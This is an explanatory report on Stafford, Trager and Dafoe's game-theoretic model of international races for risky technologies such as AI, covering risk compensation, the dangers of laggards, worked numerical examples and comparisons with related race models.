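# "Safety Not Guaranteed": Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of risky technology races

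## The paper's question and the rules of its game

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022), is a working paper in international relations about races between states for dangerous new technologies. It presents a mathematical model of two rival states. Each must decide whether to use a technology now, while it might still cause a catastrophe for both, or wait until it understands the technology better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe had mainly artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, in uses such as cyberwarfare, autonomous drones and the analysis of intelligence, but the mathematics is not specific to AI. They derived two counterintuitive results. Making a technology safer can raise the total risk of disaster, and a state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than a close rival.

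The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists the paper under November 2022. Dafoe founded GovAI and used to direct it; he now works at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's profile of him. The authors had presented the work at the 2021 meeting of the American Political Science Association, and it has gone by several names. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite a 2021 version under the title "International Strategic Dynamics of Technology Races With Safety-Performance Tradeoffs". GovAI's web page for *Safety Not Guaranteed* has a subtitle close to that one, while the PDF has the plainer "International Races for Risky Technologies". (GovAI also hosts a web app by Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, which comes from much the same team but runs on a separate model.)

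The first page of the PDF is marked "preliminary" and has a request not to cite the paper without permission, though people have cited it. No journal version seems to exist. Trager's publication list at CERIS, a diplomatic school in Brussels, has the paper under 2022 without a journal, and Dafoe's own list of selected work omits it. As late as September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh still called it a working paper in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

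### Why a state might not wait

Stafford and colleagues ask when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. Their opening example is the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear reaction might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air. His calculations were wrong, but his colleagues kept worrying until the Trinity test of 1945, which they ran anyway. Fear of a German bomb explains only part of this. Emery-Xu and colleagues note, following Daniel Ellsberg, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear Germany would lose.

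A danger of this kind is a shared risk, because one state creates it and both bear it. It tends to come with a tradeoff between safety and performance. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications could not delay the response. He knew that this made an accidental nuclear war more likely. Such a tradeoff can ease over time as states learn. Stafford and colleagues use Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's idea, from their work for the RAND Corporation, of a "break-in period" just after a new capability appears, when errors are most likely.

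It was already well established that competition makes people take more risks with other people's safety, but much less was known about when this effect is strong and when it is weak. "Safety Not Guaranteed" addresses this gap by varying how much each state knows, how steep the tradeoff between safety and performance is, and how badly each state wants to avoid losing.

They do this with a game, which is a formal description of the players, what they know, what they can choose and how much they value each outcome. The outcome depends on everybody's choices. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing plan while the others keep theirs.

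Two older bodies of theory address similar problems. Political scientists have modelled arms races for decades, but in most of these models nothing carries over from one round to the next. James Fearon's 2011 model is an exception because arms accumulate in it, but chance plays no part. Economists have modelled patent races, in which firms compete to invent something first, progress depends partly on luck, and a firm that falls far behind may give up. The waste that worries economists in these races is the losers' spending on research.

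Stafford and colleagues keep the uncertain progress and the prize for coming first, and they add a disaster that any player can cause and that hurts everyone. They also let players hold back a working technology until they can use it more safely. Together, these features give players a motive that was missing from both literatures, which is to deploy early so that the race ends before the other side does something reckless. The shared disaster was still unusual enough in 2026 for Fudenberg and Koh to name it as what separates their own model from the classic economics of research races. In a companion study, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they explain that it changes the research question to how far competitors push the technology before they stop.

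### One round of the race

The two states compete to make the technology work first, which gives the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which limits how powerful a version it can deploy. A state at knowledge level 2 can deploy a level-2 version, a level-1 version, or nothing (capability level 0).

"Deploying" (Stafford and colleagues write "implementing") covers designing a version, building it and trying to gain something with it, for instance by mass-producing a new swarming drone and threatening a rival. The effort may gain nothing because the weapon has a design flaw, the rival has a good defence, or the rival's government does not back down.

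A round goes like this:

1. Both states see both knowledge levels, their own and the rival's.
2. Each picks a capability level, from 0 up to its own knowledge level, without knowing what the other is picking.
3. The state with the more powerful version gets the "first shot". Its attempt ends in victory, in disaster, or in nothing. Only if nothing happens does the other state's attempt count. If both picked the same level above 0, a fair coin decides who goes first.
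4. If there was neither a victory nor a disaster, the race goes on. Each state below level 3 has a chance α of moving up one knowledge level before the next round, independently of the other.

The first shot models how a quick victory prevents the rival's accident. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe do not expect their results to depend on it, because even without the first shot, a victory would prevent disasters in later rounds.

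Four numbers set the odds for a single attempt by a state below level 3. The chance of disaster is δ0 if the state deploys the most powerful version its knowledge allows (full deployment), and a smaller δ1 if it deploys a version one level below that (partial deployment). The chance that nothing happens is σ1 for a level-1 version and a smaller σ2 for a level-2 version. The remaining probability is the chance of victory. So the chance of disaster depends on how far the state stays below the limit of its knowledge, while the chance that nothing happens depends only on how powerful the version is. "Safety Not Guaranteed" uses the term "low-tech performance" for 1 − σ1, the chance that a level-1 version ends the race in either victory or disaster.

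For one of their charts Stafford and colleagues set σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05, δ1 = 0.05 and α = 0.25, and let δ0 vary. With δ0 at 0.2, a state that gets its shot faces these odds:

| Knowledge level | Version deployed | Victory | Disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (full) | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 (partial) | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 (full) | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | any | 100% | 0% | 0% |

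The two rows for the level-1 version show the benefit of waiting. A state that has moved from knowledge level 1 to level 2 can deploy something equally powerful at a quarter of the risk, or it can deploy something more powerful, which brings the risk back to 20%. "Safety Not Guaranteed" restricts the parameters (σ1 + δ0 < 1, and σ1 − σ2 > δ0 − δ1) so that the more powerful version always has the better chance of winning, because otherwise there would be no tradeoff to study.

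Now suppose that one state, the leader, is at level 2 and the other, the laggard, is at level 1. "Safety Not Guaranteed" calls this the gap state. Both deploy fully. The leader's version is more powerful, so it goes first, with a 75% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. In the remaining 5% of cases the laggard goes, which adds a 1.5% chance that the laggard wins and another 1% chance of disaster. Altogether, the round has a 21% chance of ending in disaster, and the race has a 2.5% chance of continuing.

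If the leader is more careful and deploys the level-1 version, both states deploy at level 1 and the coin decides who goes first. The leader's chance of winning drops from 75% to about 34%, and the laggard's rises to 22.5%. The chance of disaster falls only slightly, from 21% to about 19%, because the laggard's less safe attempt now goes ahead much more often. The leader's caution reduces that risk substantially, to 5%, only if the laggard doesn't deploy that round.

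After a round that ends with no change, the leader has a 25% chance of reaching level 3, which practically ends the race. The leader then deploys a level-3 version, which gives it the first attempt against anything the laggard has, and a level-3 attempt can neither fail nor cause a disaster. There is a 19% chance that only the laggard moves up, which puts the two level in the tie state, and a 56% chance that neither moves up and the same decision comes up again.

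### What the states want, and what they cannot choose

Winning is worth 0 to a state, a disaster is worth −1 to both states, and losing is worth −e. The number e, which "Safety Not Guaranteed" calls enmity, lies between 0 and 1. A state with e = 0.6 is indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with a 60% chance of disaster and a 40% chance of victory. If the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would have an e near 0, while Stafford and colleagues think Russia might take a good deal more risk to develop it first. They say e is equally a measure of how desperate a state is to win, and it need not measure hatred, despite its name.

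The model assumes that e is below 1, meaning that both states would rather lose the race than share a catastrophe. For example, two governments might each prefer a world dominated by the other to a nuclear war that destroys them both. The model doesn't cover a government that would rather see everyone ruined than see its rival dominate.

The remaining payoff, −q, is for a race that never ends, with q between 0 and e. It hardly matters, because some state eventually reaches level 3 and then has no reason to hold back. Delay does not itself reduce a payoff, so a victory in round fifty is worth as much as one in round one. A state that waits risks only that its rival will win or cause a disaster in the meantime.

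In the model, a state acts safely by waiting to deploy, or by deploying a version weaker than the best it has. It does not choose a safety budget or how hard to work on research. Knowledge grows at a fixed rate α, which is free and the same for both states, so a leader cannot spend more to extend its lead and a laggard cannot speed up its research to catch up. "Safety Not Guaranteed" deliberately fixes this rate to isolate the decision about deployment.

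Other models of AI races work quite differently. The best known is the 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes it as follows. Each competitor starts with some capability and chooses a level of safety once, which is subtracted from its performance. The best performer wins for certain, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. In the later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states divide a fixed research budget between capability and safety. Findings about safety *spending* in those models do not carry over directly to Stafford and colleagues' game, where safety depends on timing and restraint.

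### Which equilibrium counts

Stafford and colleagues look for Markov-perfect equilibria in which both states follow the same plan and neither randomises. "Markov" means that a state's choice depends only on the two current knowledge levels, not on how the race reached them. "Perfect" means that each state's plan must be a best reply to the other's from every position, including positions the race may never reach.

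Such a plan can be written as (a, b, c), where a is the capability level a state deploys when it leads (level 2 against level 1), b the level it deploys when it lags, and c the level it deploys when the two have tied at level 2. Under (2, 1, 2), a state always deploys its full capability. Under (1, 0, 2), the leader deploys the safer version, the laggard deploys nothing, and both deploy level 2 if they tie. Under (0, 0, 1), neither state deploys anything until they tie or one reaches level 3, and in a tie both deploy the safer version. There are 18 possible plans, and the task is to find which of them are equilibria for given parameter values.

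The tie state, with the numbers above and e = 0.6, gives an example of such a check. If both states wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −0.3. Suppose one of them instead deploys the safer version for a single round. It has a 45% chance of winning, a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance of returning to the tie. Its expected payoff is then −0.05 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.2, which is better than −0.3. So mutual waiting is not an equilibrium, even though it would carry no risk of disaster.

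If enmity is lowered to 0.18, waiting in the tie state is worth −0.09 and breaking ranks −0.095, so mutual waiting is an equilibrium. Mutual deployment of the safer version is also an equilibrium, because each state then expects about −0.17, while one that held back for a round as its rival deployed would expect about −0.20. The first equilibrium carries no chance of disaster and the second a chance of about 9%. Which one occurs depends only on what each state expects the other to do.

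In such cases Stafford, Trager and Dafoe report the equilibrium with the lowest overall disaster risk, meaning the probability that the race ends in a disaster at some point. In the example, that risk is zero. They accept that real governments may fail to coordinate on the safer pattern, and their computations show that the choice of equilibrium matters most when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate. They use this convention so that their results describe the best case, because a danger that appears even there cannot come from bad coordination alone.

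The "best case" is only the best among Markov strategies, which depend on the current position alone. A state cannot promise to hold back for as long as its rival does, because the current position contains no record of who held back last time. Fudenberg and Koh allow such promises in part of their model, where two firms can keep to a safe pace because any departure sets off a race that never stops. Stafford and colleagues leave such strategies to future research. They were interested in what outsiders can change about a race, such as the costs, benefits and odds. If threats and promises were allowed, the lowest achievable risk might be lower than the figures they report.

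## How making a technology safer can raise the total risk

The first of the two results in *Safety Not Guaranteed* concerns δ0, the chance that an attempt at full deployment causes a disaster. If researchers lower δ0 and both states behave as before, the total risk falls or stays the same. But some states may have been holding back because full deployment was too dangerous, and a lower δ0 gives them less reason to hold back. Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation, the usual term for taking more risk because an activity has become safer. They distinguish it from moral hazard, where people take more risk because somebody else will bear the harm.

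"Safety Not Guaranteed" gives the example of fully autonomous weapons. Major military powers have held back from fielding robots that can attack without a human in the loop, because mistakes could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. If these weapons became somewhat more reliable, governments might decide they were safe enough to use even though the remaining risk was still substantial.

### Two switches in behaviour

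Stafford and colleagues plot the overall disaster risk against δ0 for a race that starts in the gap state, with the same parameters as in the odds table above. In their first chart enmity is 0.3, and behaviour changes twice as δ0 rises:

| Full deployment risk (δ0) | Leader | Laggard | Both, if they tie | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below about 17% | full | full | full | rises to about 18% |
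| about 17% to 20% | partial | waits | full | 9–10% |
| above about 20% | waits | waits | partial | about 4% |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the paper's rules; Stafford and colleagues do not report them. Within each row, the risk rises with δ0 or stays flat, which is the direct effect. The drops between rows come from the change in behaviour. Safety research lowers δ0, which moves a race up the table. If δ0 falls from 22% to 16%, each full deployment becomes about a quarter less dangerous, but the overall risk rises from about 4% to about 17%.

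Once δ0 passes 20%, the leader stops deploying even the safer version. The risk of that version hasn't changed, but the leader now expects that in a tie both sides would deploy only the safer version. Waiting still gives the laggard time to catch up, but this now matters less to the leader.

The second chart, with enmity at 0.6, has a similar shape, but the peak is higher and further to the right. By the same calculation, both states deploy fully in every position until δ0 reaches about 30%, where the overall risk is about 33%. The leader also keeps deploying the safer version however high δ0 goes, because losing is worse for it than in the first chart.

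In Proposition 1, Stafford and colleagues prove the general form of this pattern for the tie state. It applies when δ1 is low enough and σ1, the chance that a level-1 version has no result, is in an intermediate range. Below a threshold value of δ0, the lowest risk that any equilibrium allows rises steadily with δ0. At the threshold, it drops and then stays constant, however dangerous full deployment becomes.

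The conditions on σ1 are needed because, when σ1 is very low or very high, the model's restrictions on its parameters keep δ0 so small that full deployment is always worthwhile, leaving no restraint for added safety to reduce. For the gap state, Stafford and colleagues rely on numerical computation over a wide range of parameters rather than a proof. They also find that the proposition holds with more than two racers, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

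### The tie state worked through

The tie state is simple enough to work by hand. The numbers that follow are again arithmetic from the paper's rules, not results it reports. Keep enmity at 0.3 and suppose both states deploy the safer, level-1 version. The first attempt has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. It has a 50% chance of no result, in which case the second attempt goes ahead with the same 5% risk. The chance of a disaster in the round is therefore δ1(1 + σ1), or 7.5%. The whole round has no result with probability σ1², or 25%, and the tie then continues only if neither state reaches level 3, which has probability (1 − α)², or about 56%. Adding up all possible rounds gives

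overall risk = δ1(1 + σ1) / (1 − σ1²(1 − α)²) = 0.075 / 0.859 ≈ 8.7%.

Each state then expects a payoff of about −0.224. There is an 8.7% chance of a disaster, which has a payoff of −1. If there is no disaster, each state has an even chance of losing, which has a payoff of −0.3.

Now suppose one state deviates by deploying fully for a single round. It is certain to make the first attempt, and its rival's attempt rarely counts. Its expected payoff is about −δ0 − 0.014. With δ0 at 0.22, this is −0.234, so the state does better to stay with partial deployment, and partial deployment by both states is an equilibrium. With δ0 at 0.20, it is −0.214, so the state gains by deviating and the equilibrium disappears. The threshold is a δ0 of about 0.21.

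When δ0 is 0.20, both states deploy fully, and the overall risk is δ0(1 + σ2) / (1 − σ2²(1 − α)²), or about 21%. Cutting the danger of each full deployment by two percentage points has multiplied the total risk by 2.4. Both states are also worse off, with an expected payoff of about −0.33 each. Each would rather return to mutual restraint, but each would gain about 0.01 by abandoning it first. To bring the total risk back down to 8.7%, researchers would have to lower δ0 to about 8%.

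### If the rivals were never restrained

This example assumes that the two states started in the safer pattern. At a δ0 of 0.22 there is another equilibrium, in which both deploy fully and each expects about −0.35. A state that switched to the safer version for a round would expect about −0.45, because its rival would shoot first.

| δ0 | Risk if both deploy partially | Equilibrium? | Risk if both deploy fully | Equilibrium? |
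|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 8.7% | yes | 23% | yes |
| 0.20 | 8.7% | no | 21% | yes |

If the rivals are already deploying fully, the same improvement lowers the risk from 23% to 21%. With these parameters, full deployment by both is an equilibrium in the tie state at every value of δ0 that the model allows. So there would be no paradox if rivals always ended up in the riskier pattern, because making full deployment safer would then always lower the risk.

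Stafford and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on expectations in a footnote. Rivals could plausibly manage mutual restraint, since both prefer the safer pattern. But the paradox applies only to rivals who have achieved some restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh find a comparable overlap in their model of two AI firms. Restraint can't last at low levels of danger, racing and restraint are both equilibria at intermediate levels, and racing by both firms stops being an equilibrium at high levels. A less dangerous technology therefore favours racing, much as it does in "Safety Not Guaranteed". Faster safety research favours restraint in their model, because a firm that stays within safe limits can then grow almost as quickly as one that races. Whether "more safety" backfires may therefore depend on whether it means a less dangerous technology or faster safety research.

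### Why hostility makes safety research a surer bet

The more a state fears losing, the more dangerous full deployment has to be before the state holds back. When two states are tied and enmity is 0.3, they start holding back once δ0, the danger of full deployment, reaches about 0.21. When enmity is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.34. Suppose researchers lower δ0 from 0.30 to 0.20. The more hostile pair deploys fully at both levels, so its overall risk falls from about 32% to 21%. The less hostile pair holds back at 0.30 but deploys fully at 0.20, so its overall risk rises from 8.7% to 21%.

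Stafford and colleagues find that the minimum overall risk either rises with enmity or stays the same. In this example, the hostile pair is never safer than the other pair, but it already acts without restraint, so a safety advance cannot make it any less restrained. They conclude that when enmity is low, a safety advance has to be larger to reduce the total risk.

Making the most powerful version safer makes restraint less attractive, but making the weaker version safer has the opposite effect. In the tie state with enmity at 0.3 and δ0 at 0.20, lowering δ1 from 5% to 4% makes partial deployment by both sides an equilibrium again, and the lowest achievable risk falls from 21% to 7%.

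### A companion model with a milder conclusion

In the model behind the web app by Trager and colleagues, developers choose from a continuous range of safety and performance, and each level of safety has a maximum level of performance. A safety breakthrough raises that maximum at every level of safety, so a developer could keep its performance and be safer, or accept the old level of risk and perform better. Competition pushes developers towards more performance, which can cancel out the entire gain in safety.

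Modeling Cooperation, the team that built the app with Trager, describes an important exception. If developers are already at a "performance boundary", where more performance is prohibitively expensive, they won't trade added safety for performance, so safety improvements lower the risk. For developers well short of that boundary, small safety improvements may not reduce the risk, and only large ones are sure to do so.

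This resembles the pattern in "Safety Not Guaranteed", but the announcement expresses much more doubt about an outright increase in risk. According to a footnote, such an increase requires an improvement that works at all levels of performance and a particular mathematical rule for who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls it "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

A likely reason for the difference is that "Safety Not Guaranteed" has only a few capability levels. In the tie example, a state can accept only a 5% or a 20% risk per attempt, so a tiny change in δ0 can cause a large jump in the risk it takes. With a continuous choice, a state could respond to a small safety improvement by taking slightly more risk. The sudden jumps in the charts are probably largely due to this simplification. The finding that extra risk-taking partly or completely offsets safety improvements is more robust, since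 it appears in both models.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a third model, which has a similar conclusion but different actors: a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose AI, and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can reduce safety. Stronger rules for both the creator and the specialists can improve both safety and performance, because they commit each side to doing its part.

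### Is anybody holding back?

Risk compensation can happen without a rival. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) models a single AI lab that chooses its level of capabilities, C, after other people have done an amount of safety work, S. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is how much better life without the AI is than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is below k.

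When k = 1 and S = 1, the lab builds nothing and survival is certain. If S doubles to 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival drops to 61%. At S = 4 it is 47%. Safety work lowers the chance of survival here because it makes it worthwhile for the lab to do something it would otherwise have avoided. Trammell compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

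The effect reverses once the lab has no use for more capabilities. If C can't usefully go above 3, raising S from 4 to 8 leaves C unchanged and raises the chance of survival from 47% to 69%. So in Trammell's view, safety work tends to increase the total risk when the decision-maker prefers life without the technology to a catastrophe and current use is far below what it would be if safety were no concern. He expects risk compensation to usually be only partial in practice, in part because people take time to adjust.

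A reader replied that the second condition may not hold for AI. If no developer is holding back, nothing offsets the benefit of safety work. The reader added that in a more cautious world the main danger would be the one developer who underestimates the risk, and that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risk is. Trammell largely agreed about the present. He guessed that developers showed little restraint in 2024, but that this could well change as systems became more powerful and dangerous.

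Some evidence suggests that it has changed, at least for decisions about release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and explained in the system card that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. A limited set of partners got access for defensive cybersecurity work. In a statement quoted at the time by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said its eventual goal was safe deployment at scale, once there were safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built robust enough safeguards.

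Anthropic released the public version, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, less than three months after the first announcement, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It came with safeguards, and Anthropic said that queries on some topics would go to a less capable model. The US government soon ordered access suspended under export controls, according to Enterprise AI World. By September, an upgraded Fable was generally available, while the corresponding Mythos model remained limited to vetted partners, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

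A developer held a model back for safety reasons, then released a version of it when the safeguards improved, which is the sequence that risk compensation requires. This doesn't show that the total risk went up, because the safeguards may have removed more danger than the wider access added, and nobody seems to have measured the net effect. The main worry was also misuse by hackers, whereas the danger in Stafford and colleagues' game is an accident.

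Restraint in development is harder to find. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that he would prefer that as well. Both were describing restraint that depended on everyone else's, and in the tie example a small safety improvement can eliminate that kind of restraint.

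## When a state that is behind is more dangerous than a close rival

The second result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a state that is behind may cut more corners than a close rival. Whether it does depends on how much the states fear losing and on what the laggard can do with the technology it already has. Stafford and colleagues compare the situation to the end of a running race. Runners who are level would rather not cheat if a referee might notice, and runners who are far behind give up. The runner most tempted to cheat is one who is behind but could still win that way.

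A state that is behind, at knowledge level 1, can only wait or deploy fully with risk δ0. If it catches up to level 2, it can deploy something equally powerful with the smaller risk δ1.

Catching up therefore makes the laggard's attempts safer, but it may also bring the laggard into a race it had been staying out of. The total risk falls if the laggard was already gambling on its level-1 version, but usually rises if it was waiting.

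### The three regions of Proposition 2

Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern when δ1 is low enough, δ0 is in an intermediate range, and the rate of learning α is either low enough or high enough. What matters then is e(1 − σ1), which is enmity multiplied by low-tech performance:

| e(1 − σ1) | Gap state | Tie state | Riskier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2δ1 | both wait | both wait | neither (no risk) |
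| between 2δ1 and τ | laggard waits, leader waits or deploys partially | both deploy partially | tie |
| above τ | laggard deploys fully, leader partially or fully | both deploy partially | gap |

The threshold τ lies somewhere between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1.

The lower boundary generalises the earlier check of whether two tied states would both wait for level 3. Waiting is worth −e/2 to each state. A single partial attempt is worth −δ1 − σ1e/2, which is better exactly when e(1 − σ1) is greater than 2δ1. If it is smaller, even the safer version isn't worth the risk.

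A rough version of the upper boundary comes from imagining a laggard that is certain to lose if it waits. Waiting is then worth −e and one full attempt is worth −δ0 − σ1e, so the laggard gambles if e(1 − σ1) is greater than δ0. (This is only an approximation, because a laggard that waits might still catch up, and the leader might cause a disaster.) The same condition can be written as

p × e > δ0 × (1 − e),

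where p is the chance that the laggard's attempt succeeds. The left side is what it gains by turning a defeat into a victory, and the right side is what it loses by turning a defeat into a disaster. As e approaches 1, the right side shrinks to almost nothing.

Similarly, the condition on δ0 requires full deployment to be safe enough that a desperate laggard will try it, but dangerous enough that two tied states prefer the safer version.

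These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When δ1 is high, tied states don't deploy at all, so a tie is perfectly safe and a gap may not be. When both risks are low, states deploy fully in every position, and a tie can still be safer if enmity and low-tech performance are high, though the difference may be tiny. With the odds from the first table in this report and enmity at 0.6, the risk is 21.4% in the gap state and 21.0% in the tie state.

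### What the numbers look like

Stafford and colleagues chart the three regions with δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01. With these values, the model's restrictions allow low-tech performance only between 0.11 and 0.15. The example below uses 0.13, so σ1 is 0.87. The figures are calculated from the paper's rules rather than reported in it.

An attempt by the laggard has a 2% chance of victory, an 11% chance of disaster and an 87% chance of no result. A state at level 2 that deploys an equally powerful version has a 12% chance of victory and a 1% chance of disaster.

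| Enmity | Leader in the gap state | Laggard in the gap state | Overall risk, gap | Overall risk, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.15 | waits | waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.18 | waits | waits | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.18 to 0.86 | partial | waits | 7.21% | 7.24% |
| above 0.86 | partial | full | 44% | 7.2% |

At an enmity of 0.95, the laggard gambles. Both states deploy at level 1, so a coin decides who goes first. Each round has an 11.2% chance of ending in disaster and a 75.7% chance of no result. After a round with no result there is a 98% chance that neither state has learned anything, and about a 1% chance that only the laggard moves up, which makes the race a tie with a risk of 7.2%. So

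overall risk = (0.1122 + 0.7569 × 0.0099 × 0.0724) / (1 − 0.7569 × 0.9801) ≈ 44%.

The laggard causes eleven out of every twelve disasters that happen before it catches up.

The laggard accepts an 11% chance of catastrophe for a 2% chance of victory because it will almost certainly lose if it waits. At this level of enmity, a disaster is only 0.05 worse for it than losing, while winning is 0.95 better.

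At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits, and the two risks are almost identical. In both cases, nearly all attempts are partial ones by states at level 2, and one in thirteen attempts that have any result ends in disaster.

The two effects in the proposition therefore differ greatly in size in this example. A gambling laggard adds about 36 percentage points to the risk. Where a tie is riskier than a gap, the difference is 0.03 points over most of the range and 3.6 points in a narrow band. The two effects differ this much partly because learning is so slow here that the race is usually over before anyone catches up. In the previous section's example, where α was 0.25, a tie had more than twice the risk of a gap (8.7% against about 4%) when enmity was 0.3 and δ0 was 0.22.

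The dangerous region is also small. The laggard gambles only when enmity is above 0.86, which means it sees defeat as nearly as bad as a catastrophe. This threshold falls only to about 0.74 at the highest low-tech performance these parameters allow.

### The leader's reason to shoot first

A laggard that gambles also gives the leader a stronger reason to deploy the safer version instead of waiting. At an enmity of 0.95, the leader's expected payoff is about −0.52 if it deploys the safer version, −0.54 if it deploys fully for a round, and −0.58 if it waits for a round. Deploying the safer version is 0.057 better than waiting, but it would be only 0.003 better if the laggard were sure to wait.

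The leader thus wants to win now mostly to prevent an accident that the laggard might cause later. If the leader held back until level 3 while the laggard kept gambling, the overall risk would rise from 44% to about 75%.

However, the laggard is also reacting to the leader. If it could rely on the leader to wait, it would have an almost even chance of catching up before the leader reached level 3. It would then wait, because it would expect −0.73 from waiting and −0.75 from gambling for a round. Both states would be much better off, and the overall risk would be 3.6%. But a leader facing a patient laggard does slightly better by deploying the safer version for a single round (−0.23) than by waiting (−0.26). The laggard knows this and gambles, which gives the leader a much stronger reason to deploy.

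Stafford and colleagues liken these incentives to those for preventive attack, where a state strikes because it doesn't trust what its rival will do later.

### Why enmity always hurts, and why hopeless laggards give up

Most of the model's parameters can push the total risk either way, but more enmity never lowers the minimum risk. A state that deploys something riskier accepts a larger chance of disaster in return for a smaller chance of losing. The model fixes the harm from a disaster at 1, while more enmity makes losing worse, so it can only make that exchange more attractive. In the table above, the risk in each column rises or stays the same as enmity increases.

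Low-tech performance has a different effect, because a laggard needs some chance of winning before it will gamble. In the example, if low-tech performance were only 0.12, the laggard's attempts would succeed 1% of the time, and by the rough rule it would gamble only if enmity were above 0.92. At 0.11, the laggard could cause disasters but never win, so it would give up however high enmity was.

A race is often safest when the laggard is hopelessly far behind. It becomes more dangerous as the laggard grows capable enough to gamble, and safer again if the laggard draws level. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Russia's investment in tactical nuclear weapons may be a real example of a state accepting a higher risk of escalation because it fears falling behind.

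### Three variations on the game

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe checked whether the result survives changes to the rules.

In the version with private risks, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give the example of the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed over 15,000 people. A leader no longer has any reason to prevent its rival's accidents, but Proposition 2 still holds, so the laggard's own gamble is enough to produce the result without pre-emption by the leader.

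When no level is safe, full deployment at level 3 is more likely to succeed than at other levels but just as dangerous, so states have less reason to wait for it. A large gap is more dangerous than either a small gap or a tie if enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but it is the safest of the three if either is low.

With three racers, one leader and two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity or low-tech performance is relatively low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. These results come from numerical examples.

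### How much the rules build in

The laggard is reckless partly because the game gives a state at level 1 no cautious version to deploy, since there is nothing below level 1. A real laggard could often deploy something weaker that it understood well, and the jump from 7% to 44% might then be smaller. The variation without a safe level is consistent with this suspicion. When the gap is large, the laggard is at level 1, facing a rival at level 3, and still has no cautious option, but when the gap is small, it is at level 2 and has one.

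The comparison also mixes closeness with knowledge, because both states in Proposition 2's "tie" are at level 2 and so know more in total than they do in the gap. If they are tied at level 1 instead, with the numbers above and enmity at 0.95, waiting is an equilibrium, but one state almost always reaches level 2 first, which opens the dangerous gap. By the same arithmetic, their overall risk is about 43%, almost as high as in the gap itself. Catching up therefore makes the race safer partly because the laggard learns more.

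The fixed rate of progress also matters, because it means a frustrated laggard can only gamble or hope for luck. Stafford and colleagues expect that if states could choose their effort, and a race ended when one side gave up, effort and corner-cutting would both peak around when the laggard was about to drop out. Some gaps would still be dangerous, but they leave that analysis to future work. They also think a state would rarely deploy early just to escape the cost of racing.

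Fudenberg and Koh do let competitors choose their speed, and a laggard is much less of a threat in their model. The danger depends only on how far the most advanced firm has gone beyond a safety threshold, so a follower that races at full speed adds no risk until it catches up. In their more restrained equilibrium, the follower races at full speed while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the threshold, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Whether laggards are dangerous therefore depends heavily on whether a less advanced system can also cause a catastrophe.

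### Models in which a close race is worst

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the report version of their 2016 article, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In its model, the team with the highest capability minus safety is certain to win, and only the winner builds an AI.

Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team expects a payoff of s(1 − e) from losing. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be roughly its chance of a successful outcome. Winning this way isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is bigger than e.

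With e = 0.95, disaster is certain in an exact tie. The risk falls to 89% with a lead of 0.1, 47% with a lead of 0.5, and zero with a lead of 0.95 or more. The laggard never deploys anything in this model, so it never causes an accident. It affects the risk only by forcing the leader to hurry, and this pressure is greatest when the laggard is right behind.

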